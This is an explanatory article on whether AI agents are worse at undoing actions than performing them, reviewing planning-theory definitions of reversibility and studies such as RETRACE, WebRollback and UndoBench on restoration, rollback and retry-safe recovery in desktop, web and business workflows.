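# Are AI agents worse at undoing things than at starting them?

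## What it means to be worse at undoing than at doing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to set up a project review for Thursday at three, invite four colleagues, reserve a room and share the agenda. An hour later, the worker asks it to remove every trace of the meeting. Setting up the meeting is a forward task, which changes a starting state into a wanted new state. Removing it is the matching reverse task, which restores the starting state or one that the people concerned accept as equivalent. If an agent succeeds at the forward task in 90 out of 100 attempts and at the reverse task in 70 out of 100, it has a reversal gap of 20 percentage points.

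Researchers have focused mostly on forward tasks, in which an agent does something rather than undoes it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing benchmarks test agents almost exclusively in conditions where nothing goes wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds the same imbalance in work on computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Whether this has made agents worse at undoing than at doing is an empirical question. It is hard to pose because "undoing" covers several kinds of work and some reversals are impossible for any agent.

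### The agent, the harness and the checker

A model on its own only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, handles errors and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together. This matters for reversal because a harness could save a copy of the calendar before every change and restore it on request. Such a return to a saved state, called a rollback, would let a model with no skill at undoing score well.

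The checker is the program or procedure that decides whether a task, or its reversal, succeeded. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. For the forward half of the calendar task, a checker can look for one event with the right time and guests. For the reverse half, it must confirm that the review is gone and that any other changes the agent made were undone. For example, if the agent moved a one-to-one meeting from Thursday to Friday to clear the slot, that meeting has to be back on Thursday.

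A matching screen is not enough either. Bang and colleagues divide a computer's state into visible and hidden parts, and give the example of a configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. Their checker compares the visible screens, then replays the actions that originally came next to test whether they still produce the original outcome from the restored state. In the calendar example, trying again to reserve the room for three o'clock would reveal that an agent had deleted the event but left the old reservation in place.

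### Restoring, compensating, winding down, recovering and stopping

| Kind of work | What it does | In the calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Puts the earlier state back exactly, within a stated boundary | The organiser's calendar, the room and the access to the agenda are as they were |
| Compensation | Makes up for an earlier action with a new one, without erasing it | The guests receive a cancellation and an apology |
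| Winding down | Ends an activity or commitment in good order, with its loose ends closed | The guests know, the room is free and nobody delivers lunch |
| Recovery | Gets a task back on course after an error or fault | One invitation bounces, and the agent corrects the address and sends it again |
| Stopping | Takes no further action | Two guests have invitations and two do not |

The definition of restoration needs its boundary, because without one a checker has nothing definite to check. "Every trace", taken literally, includes the mail server's logs and the memories of four colleagues. If the boundary is the organiser's own calendar, exact restoration may take one click.

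Compensation comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that run so long that they delay others. It proposes splitting each one into a sequence of shorter transactions, with a guarantee that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend the part that did. *Mnemosyne* (2026) applies the idea to AI-generated workflows. It records a compensation as a new step and keeps the original for audit, changing only which records are in effect. It also rejects a compensation that would leave a record in effect when one it depends on no longer is, such as a lunch order for a cancelled meeting.

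An agent can do well on one row of the table and badly on another. Silently deleting the meeting may restore the organiser's calendar perfectly and still leave four people to turn up to an empty room. A courteous cancellation winds the meeting down but adds four messages to the guests' inboxes, so it would fail a strict test of restoration that included those inboxes.

"Recovery" is the loosest of these terms, and the two papers that discuss it most use it differently. Sah and colleagues study, among other faults, the lost confirmation, in which a remote service carries out a request but the connection drops before the reply arrives. An agent that asked the service to create an event then doesn't know whether the event exists. To recover well, it checks and then carries on, with nothing to undo. If it retries without checking, it can create a second event and send a second round of invitations.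 For Bang and colleagues, recovery means returning to an earlier intact state and resuming from there, so restoration is a means of recovery. A high score on one kind of recovery is therefore weak evidence of ability at the other.

Sah and colleagues point out that a benchmark that inspects only final answers may fail an agent that halted safely and pass one that blindly repeated a completed action. Halting was the better choice, but somebody still has to deal with the half-sent invitations.

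### Reversibility in planning theory

Automated planning is a branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Its researchers call an action reversible if further actions can restore the state before it. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of loading a package onto a truck, which can be undone by unloading it from the same truck at the same place.

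Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work in STRIPS, a simple and long-established notation. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a set of facts that it deletes, del(*a*), and a set that it adds, add(*a*). The state after the action is

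*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

and the action is reversible in *s* if there is a sequence of actions π such that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

Booking the review deletes the fact "Thursday at three is free" and adds "the review is on Thursday at three". Cancelling reverses both changes, so π has length one. If the state also includes the fact "a guest has read the invitation", and the booking adds it, then π no longer exists, because no action in any calendar program deletes that fact. Whether the booking is reversible therefore depends on what one counts as part of the state, which is the boundary problem again.

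An action can be reversible even if the agent doesn't know how to reverse it. Suppose the agent sets a calendar to private. If the calendar was public before, the agent can undo this by making it public again; if only the team could see it, the agent can share it with the team. The action is reversible in both cases, but the calendar looks the same afterwards, so the agent can't tell from it which step to take. Faber and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible only if one fixed sequence, the reverse plan, undoes it whatever the earlier state was. Morak and colleagues restate a theorem that, if the plan must work in every possible state, neither the action nor any step of the reverse plan can involve a fact outside the action's preconditions. An action that overwrites a setting fails this condition if its preconditions don't specify the old value. The agent can get around this by recording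 the old value before overwriting it.

Finding a way to undo an action can also be hard. In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning, which is PSPACE-hard. The proof takes any planning problem and adds an entry action, which leads from an outside state to the problem's starting state, and an exit action, which leads from its goal back to the outside state. The entry action is reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution. Faber and colleagues report that the question is still NP-complete when a single reverse plan of modest length must work in every state. These are worst-case results, and everyday reversals such as cancelling a meeting can still be easy. But on standard assumptions, they rule out a quick general test of whether an agent can reverse any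 given action in any system.

Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how many steps undoing it takes. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, therefore define reversibility both within *K* steps and without a limit. An agent that wipes a calendar of three hundred appointments might be able to rebuild it from old emails, but this would take thousands of steps. The deletion is then reversible in the unlimited sense but irreversible for an agent limited to twenty actions.

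Whether an action can be undone may also depend on chance. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, call an action weakly reversible if undoing it is possible and strongly reversible if undoing it is guaranteed, however the uncertain steps turn out. Asking four guests to delete an email offers at most weak reversibility. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that grades actions on five levels of reversibility before an agent takes them. Given this uncertainty, the paper treats the inverse sequences that the guardrail derives as hypotheses, with no proof that they will work.

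### World, skill and tendency

An agent may fail to undo something because of the world, its own skill or its tendency to act unasked. Grinsztajn and colleagues define two quantities that help separate the world's contribution from the agent's. The first, φ<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*), is the probability that an agent following policy π (a rule for choosing actions) returns to state *s* after taking action *a* there. The second, φ(*s*, *a*), is the highest value of that probability that any policy can reach. The world accounts for the gap between φ and 1, and the agent accounts for the difference φ − φ<sub>π</sub>.

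In the calendar case, the agent may be unable to undo its changes for reasons outside its own ability. It may have overwritten the only copy of the notes attached to the displaced one-to-one. It may have a tool for creating events but none for deleting them. The guests may already have rearranged their afternoons. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish reversible actions, such as creating a file, from compensable ones, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee, and irreversible ones, such as a settled payment. They argue that a better planner cannot unsend an email and that only different tools would make such actions easier to undo. Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it does not establish how often agents meet each kind of action. They also distinguish the agent's working context, which software can always cut back to an earlier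 point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part, so removing the invitations from the agent's context would still leave them in four inboxes.

Simulated control tasks show more clearly how the environment contributes to the difficulty of undoing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) covers agents that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting the environment between attempts. Some of them learn a separate policy for getting back to the start. Those policies work when a deviation is easy to reverse, but when the forces pulling the agent in exceed what its motors can produce, they fail, and more practice at returning would not help.

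An agent fails for lack of skill when a competent person with the same tools could have undone the change. For example, the agent has a delete button and permission to use it, but it removes only one meeting from a weekly series that was entirely new, or forgets to move the one-to-one back to Thursday.

Tendency concerns whether an agent undoes things when nobody asks it to. Suppose the agent books the review in the wrong week, notices, and creates a correct event but leaves the wrong one in place. If told to delete the wrong event, it does so at once. This agent is capable of instructed reversal, the undoing an agent attempts on request, but lacks spontaneous reversal, the undoing it starts by itself. φ<sub>π</sub> doesn't distinguish this agent from an unskilled one, since both fail to return. Distinguishing them requires a second trial with an explicit request to undo.

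Bang and colleagues ran that kind of comparison by placing computer-use agents in an erroneous state and either letting them continue the original task or instructing them to return to a particular earlier state. Without the instruction, the agents rarely tried to return. With it, they succeeded far more often but still often failed, and the researchers conclude that the ability is latent. That is plausible but gives the agents' skill a little too much credit. The instruction also showed them the screen they had to return to, and that information may explain part of the improvement.

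Measuring a reversal gap directly requires testing agents on a forward task and its reverse, with the same objects, tools and permissions. Neither this experiment nor *UndoBench* does this. One compares prompted with unprompted recovery, and the other compares the same workflow with and without a fault.

### Which direction counts as forward

Opening a drawer undoes closing it, and closing it undoes opening it. In *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning*, Yildirim, Rauso and colleagues (2026) note that a robot's pick-and-place is likewise undone by another pick-and-place. But a robot that has pushed a cube across a table cannot bring it back by withdrawing its arm, because it never gripped the cube. It has to grasp the cube and carry it back. They therefore define undoing as restoring the world to its earlier state, whatever motion that takes. Which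 action counts as undoing still depends on which came first, so if the robot had started by carrying the cube to the left, pushing it back to the right would be the undoing.

Deciding which task is the forward one takes a criterion beyond the actions themselves. It can be the order of events, the instruction, or the default state, meaning the condition in which people normally leave the thing. For the project review, all three make creating the event the forward task: it came first, the worker asked for it, and it filled a slot that is empty by default. The criteria conflict if the worker asks the agent to clear Friday. Deleting the meetings is then the forward task by order and by instruction, but it moves the calendar towards its default. The reverse task is to recreate every meeting with its guests, notes and links, which is harder because the deletion destroyed information.

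Sometimes the environment itself makes an action harder to undo than to do. Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network to judge which of two observations came first, because events that always occur in one order probably have an irreversible step between them. If the change from A to B is as common as the change from B to A, the network can't tell which came first. They caution that a fixed order can also come from an agent's habit of visiting one place before another, even if going back is easy.

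The choice of which task to label "forward" can change the sign of a result. If an agent creates calendar events correctly in 90% of attempts and deletes them correctly in 70%, its reversal gap is 20 points when creation is the forward task. If the test starts with a full calendar and deletion is the forward task, the gap is minus 20 points. This agent is bad at deleting, which is different from being bad at undoing. An agent with a difficulty specific to reversal would delete an event less reliably when undoing its own earlier step than when handling the same deletion as a new request.

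## Returning a computer to an earlier state

The most detailed evidence on restoration by AI agents comes from a desktop computing experiment by Bang and colleagues, which compared agents with and without an instruction to go back. The researchers used their testing framework, RETRACE, to push a computer-use agent off course partway through a task and measure how often the agent returned the computer to its earlier state. They did not pair the reversal with a forward task, so their results cannot be used to calculate a reversal gap.

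The study tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, the computer-use version of GPT-5.4, and three with downloadable weights. Of those three, Qwen3.5-9B is a general model, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B had extra training in operating computers. Stronger agents now exist. Sonnet 4.6 completed about 70% of the study's tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop jobs. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the verified version of that benchmark.

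### The replay test

The tasks come from OSWorld, which runs on Linux, and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. A task might be to copy a table from a spreadsheet into a report. Each task has its own checker.

Each model first attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep the runs that succeed. They then replay each run's recorded clicks and keystrokes three times and discard the run unless the task succeeds every time. Otherwise, a slow-loading window, rather than the agent, might cause a later failure. In the remaining runs, they pick points to which the agent will have to return. One might be after the agent has copied the table and switched to the report, but before it has pasted.

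The researchers replay the run up to that point, then tell the same model to do something wrong that is drastic enough to change the whole scene, such as opening a terminal window over the report. The short-distance version allows one wrong action, and the long-distance version allows up to five. GPT-5.4 was allowed two in the short-distance version because it usually used the first to take a screenshot. The researchers drop short-distance cases in which the screen barely changed.

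The agent now has a limited number of steps. In the test of spontaneous reversal, it keeps its original task and usual prompt. In the test of instructed reversal, it gets a new prompt with a screenshot of the earlier state, labeled as the goal, and instructions to compare the current screen with the screenshot and finish when the two match.

Replaying the remaining actions then exposes changes that a screenshot would miss. If the agent copied a file name while it was off course, the clipboard no longer holds the table, but the report looks the same. The recorded "paste" command then puts the file name into the report instead of the table, and the task's checker rejects the result.

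In symbols, the verdict on a return is

*R* = *R*<sub>O</sub> ∧ *R*<sub>TC</sub>

where *R*<sub>O</sub> is 1 if the final screen matches the target screen, and *R*<sub>TC</sub> is 1 if the remaining actions still complete the original task. The return succeeds only if both are 1. The screens must score at least 0.99 on an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The replay half draws on predictive state representations, a theory that describes a state by what would follow from it under different sequences of actions.

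RETRACE tries only one such sequence, the rest of the original run, so it checks only the parts of the computer's state that the run depends on. If the agent deleted an unrelated photo on its way back, the replay would still succeed and RETRACE would count the state as restored. The test can also be too strict. Recorded clicks land at fixed positions, so the replay might fail if a window came back slightly to the left, even though any user would call it restored.

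Bang and colleagues checked these verdicts against human judgement in cases where RETRACE disagreed with another method. People sided with RETRACE 82% of the time against replay alone and 63% of the time against screen comparison alone, which supports using the two together. Against GPT-5.4, which judged from the screenshots and the record of actions, people sided with RETRACE only 54% of the time. On a sample of 50 cases, that is hardly better than chance, so RETRACE has no proven advantage over a capable model as judge.

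### Results without and with an instruction

The table shows how often agents given no instruction returned to the earlier state in the short-distance version on OSWorld, averaged over three sets of cases.

| Model | At most 2 steps | At most 4 steps | At most 5 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
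| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

For the three general-purpose models, the rate falls as the number of steps grows. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps do not fix the agents' weakness. But these agents still had a task to finish, and nobody had told them to stop at the earlier state. An agent that closed the stray terminal on its first step and pasted the table on its second would have undone the mistake and made progress, but RETRACE would count this as a failure because the final screen no longer matched the target. The rates in the two-step column are therefore probably a better measure of how often these models undo mistakes without being told to, and even those may be too low. In some cases the agent also had no need to go back, since an agent can often continue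 from its current state.

This explanation fits EvoCUA-32B less well, because it hardly ever returned at any limit. Its average was below 1% in the main results and slightly higher in the repeated measurements in the table. The researchers also compared the agents' written reasoning with the text of the recovery prompts, and found much less similarity when the agents had no instruction to return. This is weak evidence that the agents never tried to return, because an agent that closes a window in passing would not describe this in the language of a recovery prompt.

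With the instruction, the success rate rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen improved most, but even the best of them failed often enough that the researchers see much room for improvement. The two specialised agents improved considerably less. The researchers suggest that heavy training on "one-directional" runs, in which an agent only works towards finishing a task, may have weakened their ability to return to an earlier state.

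That account fits the detailed figures for EvoCUA-32B better than those for UI-TARS. In tests that added a written summary of the target state to the picture, UI-TARS restored 27% to 32% of the short-distance OSWorld cases, depending on its settings. Its unprompted rates were 7% to 12%, so it improved about as much as the five models did on average. EvoCUA-32B restored only 0% to 4% in the same tests, but it reached 14% to 20% on Windows, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of the ability. *EvoCUA* (2026) and *UI-TARS* (2025) also both describe training in repairing mistakes, so the training was not purely one-directional.

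In the long-distance version, the general-purpose agents again responded better to the instruction than the specialised ones. UI-TARS restored 13% to 27% of these cases, somewhat fewer than at short distance. EvoCUA-32B restored 5% to 21%, more than at short distance, even though it had more to undo. There may be too few cases to explain why. A single change to the setting that controls randomness in the model's output raised EvoCUA-32B's successes from 5 of 63 cases (7.9%) to 13 (20.6%).

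### Effects on the finished task

Going back is useful to an agent mainly if it then completes the task. Bang and colleagues first tested this by having the harness return the agent to an earlier state. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, used another model to find the step where each attempt went wrong, and rebuilt an earlier state by resetting the machine and replaying the recorded actions. EvoCUA-32B then got five fresh attempts from that state. Resuming partway through worked better than starting from the beginning, and the advantage was largest when they counted only the first attempt or two. A reliable rollback would therefore help even EvoCUA-32B, which was the worst of the agents at returning by itself.

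The researchers then had the agents return the computer to an earlier state themselves. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked for errors and selected the state to return to. The agent had up to ten steps to reach it before resuming the task. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed over two runs, with the variation the researchers reported.

| Model | Without returns | With returns | Change in points |
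|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

The researchers conclude that accurate returns help and poor ones do harm. The changes fit this conclusion, since the two general-purpose models improved and the two specialised ones got worse. But none of the changes clearly exceeds the larger of the two variations beside it, so with only two runs each, all four changes could be due to chance.

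A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-9B gives somewhat firmer support. Over three runs, the model's success rate rose from 39.4% ± 1.2 to 44.3% ± 1.9 when the agent returning the computer to an earlier state saw only the history up to that state. But this was the best of four versions, and the others gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

The paper's examples show how an imperfect return can lead to errors. One agent had to right-align the text on a slide. After an imperfect return, the mouse pointer was resting on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. Another agent had to change a font, but a terminal window covered the font menu. The agent scrolled in search of Times New Roman as if the menu were still open. The harness may contribute to such errors. After a return, it deletes the later part of the agent's history and tells the agent that the environment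 has recovered, but the procedure as described doesn't check whether it has.

### Is the ability latent?

Bang and colleagues call the agents' ability to return a computer to an earlier state "latent rather than absent". The one real strength of their argument is that the agents faced the same cases with and without the instruction.

But the instruction also gave the agent a screenshot of its target and told it when to stop. The uninstructed agent had the same screenshot in its history but had to work out which earlier screen mattered. People who ask an assistant to undo something rarely supply a picture of how things were. A third condition with a bare request, such as "undo what you just did", would show how much of the 18-point gain came from the request itself rather than from the added screenshot and stopping instruction.

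The selection of cases also limits the conclusion. Every case comes from a task the model had already completed, in a run that replayed reliably. About 64% of the candidate cases passed the replay filter. On OSWorld the share was around 70% for four of the models but only 18% for UI-TARS, so the results for UI-TARS come from an unusually stable subset of its runs. Software that changes by itself, for example through notifications or network delays, is underrepresented and probably harder to restore.

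The mistakes were also unusual, because the model made them on purpose and they changed the whole screen. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) observes that in ordinary desktop work an error often becomes apparent only several steps later. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from mistakes that agents really made, but measures whether the agent finishes the task, which it can do without restoring anything.

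Comparisons between models need similar care, because each model's cases came from its own successful runs. Browser tasks made up a quarter of the short-distance OSWorld cases for UI-TARS and none of those for EvoCUA-32B, which could explain some of the difference between the two. Task type is less likely to explain the gap between EvoCUA-32B and Claude, because both models' cases came mostly from office programs.

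It is also not always clear what counts as restored. Pairs of human raters gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was a moderate 0.45 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters saw only disputed cases, though, so they would probably agree more often on a random sample. Agreement is much lower when people have to choose between repairs. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.15 between pairs of people choosing the better of two plans for repairing damage by an agent. Errors in judging restoration make the exact percentages in RETRACE uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole 18-point gain, because the same checker judged both conditions.

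The lack of a forward task in RETRACE matters most for whether agents are worse at undoing. An instructed agent had to reproduce a particular screen almost exactly, in a few steps, and leave everything in place for a blind replay. Few ordinary tasks demand such precision. Researchers could show the agent a screen from later in its successful run, at the same distance, and ask it to get there under the same checker. If it reached later screens no more often than earlier ones, its trouble would lie in hitting an exact target in either direction. Until someone runs that test, RETRACE supports only the narrower claim that general-purpose agents return more often when they are asked and shown where to go, but remain unreliable at it.

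### Agents with a way back built in

Other researchers have tried to give agents an explicit way to go back, so that the model doesn't have to improvise one. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for web agents by recording the address of every page the agent visits. After each action, the model judges whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks any earlier step from a list, and the harness reloads that page and removes the later steps from the agent's history. Many web agents already have a "back" command, but it goes back only one page at a time.

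The researchers compared this agent with one that had only the ordinary "back" command, on two benchmarks that use live websites. Each result below is the average of three runs of at most 16 steps.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary "back" command | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% ± 3.6 | 24.1% ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% ± 1.7 | 44.3% ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% ± 0.7 | 27.4% ± 0.9 |
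| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% ± 1.6 | 51.9% ± 4.2 |

Rollback helped in every row, and in the second and third rows the gain is well outside the stated variation. GPT-4o also improved, from 38.5% to 43.5% on a sample of 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to agents wasting fewer steps when they are stuck. Agents without the new command had to restart or repeatedly go back one step to escape a wrong state in 19% of tasks, compared with 7% for agents that had it.

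A more automatic method always moves the agent to the page with the highest estimated value. An agent using it jumped between pages more often and completed fewer tasks than the rollback agent. A page on a good path can have a low estimated value until the agent is nearly done, so a method that follows the estimates abandons good paths too early.

The experiment measures whether the agent completes its task, so it does not strictly test restoration. Reloading an address restores the page but does not necessarily undo what the agent did there. If the agent has put a book in a shopping basket, going back to the home page may well leave it in the basket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and sent emails need separate treatment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface for such cases. Before a rollback, a dialog shows the user which steps the software would restore or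 replay and marks the effects it cannot make up for automatically, so that the user does not expect the "undo" button to reverse everything.

Desktop programs have no address to reload, so Lu and colleagues make the agent work out its own way back to an earlier state. Their system, BEAP-Agent, treats a task as a search through a tree of screens. It follows one branch until it gets stuck, then returns to an earlier fork and tries another. GPT-4o plans the subtasks and tracks progress, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B does the clicking and typing. When GPT-4o judges that a path has failed, UI-TARS uses the record of its actions to generate the steps back. GPT-4o checks the result and has UI-TARS try again if the return failed. Once the return succeeds, the system records the failed path and makes a new plan that avoids it.

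BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. Removing the progress tracker lowered the score more, to 23.6%, so tracking progress may have mattered more than the ability to go back.

BEAP-Agent tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks. Its attempts took 2.7 steps on average, and 65.5% of them succeeded, including over 80% of those in the Chrome browser. In RETRACE, the same UI-TARS model restored at most about 30% of short-distance cases. BEAP-Agent had guidance from GPT-4o and could try repeatedly, which may explain part of the difference. Its standard for success was also easier to meet, because the tracker only had to accept that the agent was back in a valid state, even if the clipboard had the wrong contents.

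## Repairing business workflows that fail partway

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer for a subscription renewal. The service makes the charge, but its confirmation is lost and the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent or its harness repeats the request, the customer pays twice.

Sah and colleagues built *UndoBench* to measure how agents cope with faults like this one. Its 36 workflows come from eight kinds of business software, including payments, customer records, databases and cloud services, and the researchers kept 12 of them for the final test. Despite its name, the benchmark measures recovery and hardly any undoing. For example, if a customer has already paid, the agent has to avoid charging them again rather than refund the payment.

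### The same workflow with and without a fault

Each trial runs one workflow twice with the same model, harness and random seed, once normally and once with a single fault. The checker inspects the final state of the services and a log of every change they made, so a duplicate charge fails the run even if everything else is correct.

A run with a fault can also fail because the agent could not have done the task anyway. To set such cases aside, Sah and colleagues calculate a conditional recovery rate. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the agent succeeds in trial *i* without the fault, and *F*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it succeeds with the fault. The rate is

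Σ *C*<sub>i</sub>*F*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *C*<sub>i</sub>

or the share of trials solved without the fault that the agent also solved with it.

The main study used two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 paired trials. In every run with a fault, the service made the change but the confirmation was lost. The models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%.

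That rate averages three ways of handling errors. Under plain retry, the harness repeats a failed call up to three times, whatever the error, and the models recovered in 42.8% of eligible trials. The second adds idempotency keys, which are labels on requests that let a supporting server answer a repeated request with the original result instead of acting again. This raised the rate to 53.5%, although only three of the 12 test services supported keys. The third, EvoUndo-RB1, keeps a journal of changes on the agent's side. It could neither inspect the services nor call any ready-made action to reverse a change, so it fell back on retrying and recovered in 43.9% of trials.

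Sah and colleagues later ran the same test on two commercial models. The table compares all the models under plain retry.

| Models | Success without a fault | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.0% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.1% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

The commercial models recovered about half as often as the much smaller Llama models. The results for individual workflows suggest that the score depends more on how services handle repeated requests than on a model's skill at recovering. With the Llama models and plain retry, that handling decided the outcome in eight workflows, of which three recovered every time and five never did. One of the three switches traffic to a new version of a cloud service, and doing so twice has the same result as doing it once. One of the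 five renews a customer's service contract, and that service treats every repeated request as another renewal.

The harness also seems to have sent most of the repeated requests. In the main study, a fault added an average of 0.86 tool calls per run but only 0.28 calls to the model, so the model had little chance to check whether the first request had gone through.

The percentages are uncertain. The researchers repeated each workflow 20 times per model and harness, but we can't learn much about how agents would do on other workflows from repeating the same 12. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for conditional recovery runs from 2.7% to 43.9% for Gemini and from 0% to 50% for GLM. The 10.7-point advantage of idempotency keys in the main study has an interval from 0 to 24.2 points.

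### Before, during and after the change

The timing of the fault made a large difference to recovery. Four of the test workflows allow a realistic interruption before the service changes anything, halfway through the change, or after the change but before the confirmation. The table shows conditional recovery on these four workflows for the two commercial models combined. The last row shows results for a harness that checks for the earlier change before it retries.

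| Handling of errors | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| EvoUndo-RB1 | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the change is made, there is nothing to repair, so repeating the request is correct and all four methods do about equally well. Across all 12 workflows, plain retry recovered in 78.4% of eligible trials when the fault came before the change and in 21.5% when it came after. The models and the retry rule were the same in both cases, so it is hard to treat recovery as a single ability.

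Interrupted changes come closest to needing some undoing, because they leave something half-finished. Checking first allowed only the cloud workflow to recover. The check found the new version of the service already in place, so the harness skipped that step and the agent went on to switch the traffic. In the workflow that used Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the interruption left a lock file behind, and Git wouldn't continue while the file was there. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a half-finished upload, so the harness sent the file again. In the database workflow, part of a new table existed, but the database's catalogue didn't list it yet.

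Deleting the lock file would have been a small repair, but the harness had no routine for it. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the damage is not enough without a permitted action to repair it. These failures stem at least partly from the world the agent was given, so they are weak evidence about its skill.

### Keys on every server

To find out how much recovery depended on the services, Sah and colleagues added support for idempotency keys to all 12 workflows and ran the commercial models again. Conditional recovery rose from 33.2% with partial support to 97.2%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. Of the 21 failures, 17 happened before the model had called any tool, because the model provider returned an error or an invalid response. In the other four, the server ignored the repeated request, but the model produced an empty or unreadable call later in the task.

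The change closed about 96% of the gap between 33.2% and perfect recovery without altering the models. Nearly all of the measured shortfall therefore depended on a harness that retries combined with services that act on every repeat. With keys everywhere, a blind repeat does no harm, so the test no longer requires judgement and the result doesn't show that the models are good at recovering. A model that checked before repeating might also have closed much of the gap on the original services, if the harness had let it decide whether to repeat.

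The main test also gives too much credit for not retrying. In a separate set of trials with lost confirmations, the harness that checks before retrying recovered every time in the 11 workflows that agents could complete at all. But in seven of the 12 workflows it had no way to check, so it didn't retry. That worked because the change had always gone through. If the request had been lost instead, not retrying would have left the customer's subscription unrenewed.

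*UndoBench* barely tests agents' ability to undo actions. Its classification of faults includes one that occurs while an agent is compensating for an earlier action, but Sah and colleagues didn't test it. They label nine of the 12 test workflows as allowing compensation, but they never ask an agent to compensate for anything. The checker also counts every extra change that a service makes, so an agent that noticed a second charge and refunded it would still fail. Gemini's drop from 81.0% to 21.1% therefore shows a gap in recovery and can't be used to estimate a gap in reversal.

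### When the model decides whether to retry

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email, social media and software deployment. In the basic set-up, the harness passes every error on to the model, which decides whether to look up what happened, wait, try again or ask a human operator. Li pairs timeouts in which the service made the change with identical timeouts in which it did not, so a model can't succeed by always retrying or by never retrying.

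Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs where the confirmation was lost. They usually looked up the earlier request before repeating it. Two weaker models did this less reliably and produced duplicates in 18% of these runs. When the request had never gone through, the agents repeated it and completed the task 99% of the time.

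Li then added a harness that automatically retries timeouts and server errors, as many software libraries do by default. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 79% to 51% for GPT-6 Sol, from 77% to 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 74% to 51% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The weakest of the four models fell from 59% to 48%. The automatic retries almost eliminated the differences between the models, because whenever a confirmation was lost, the harness repeated the action before the model received a result.

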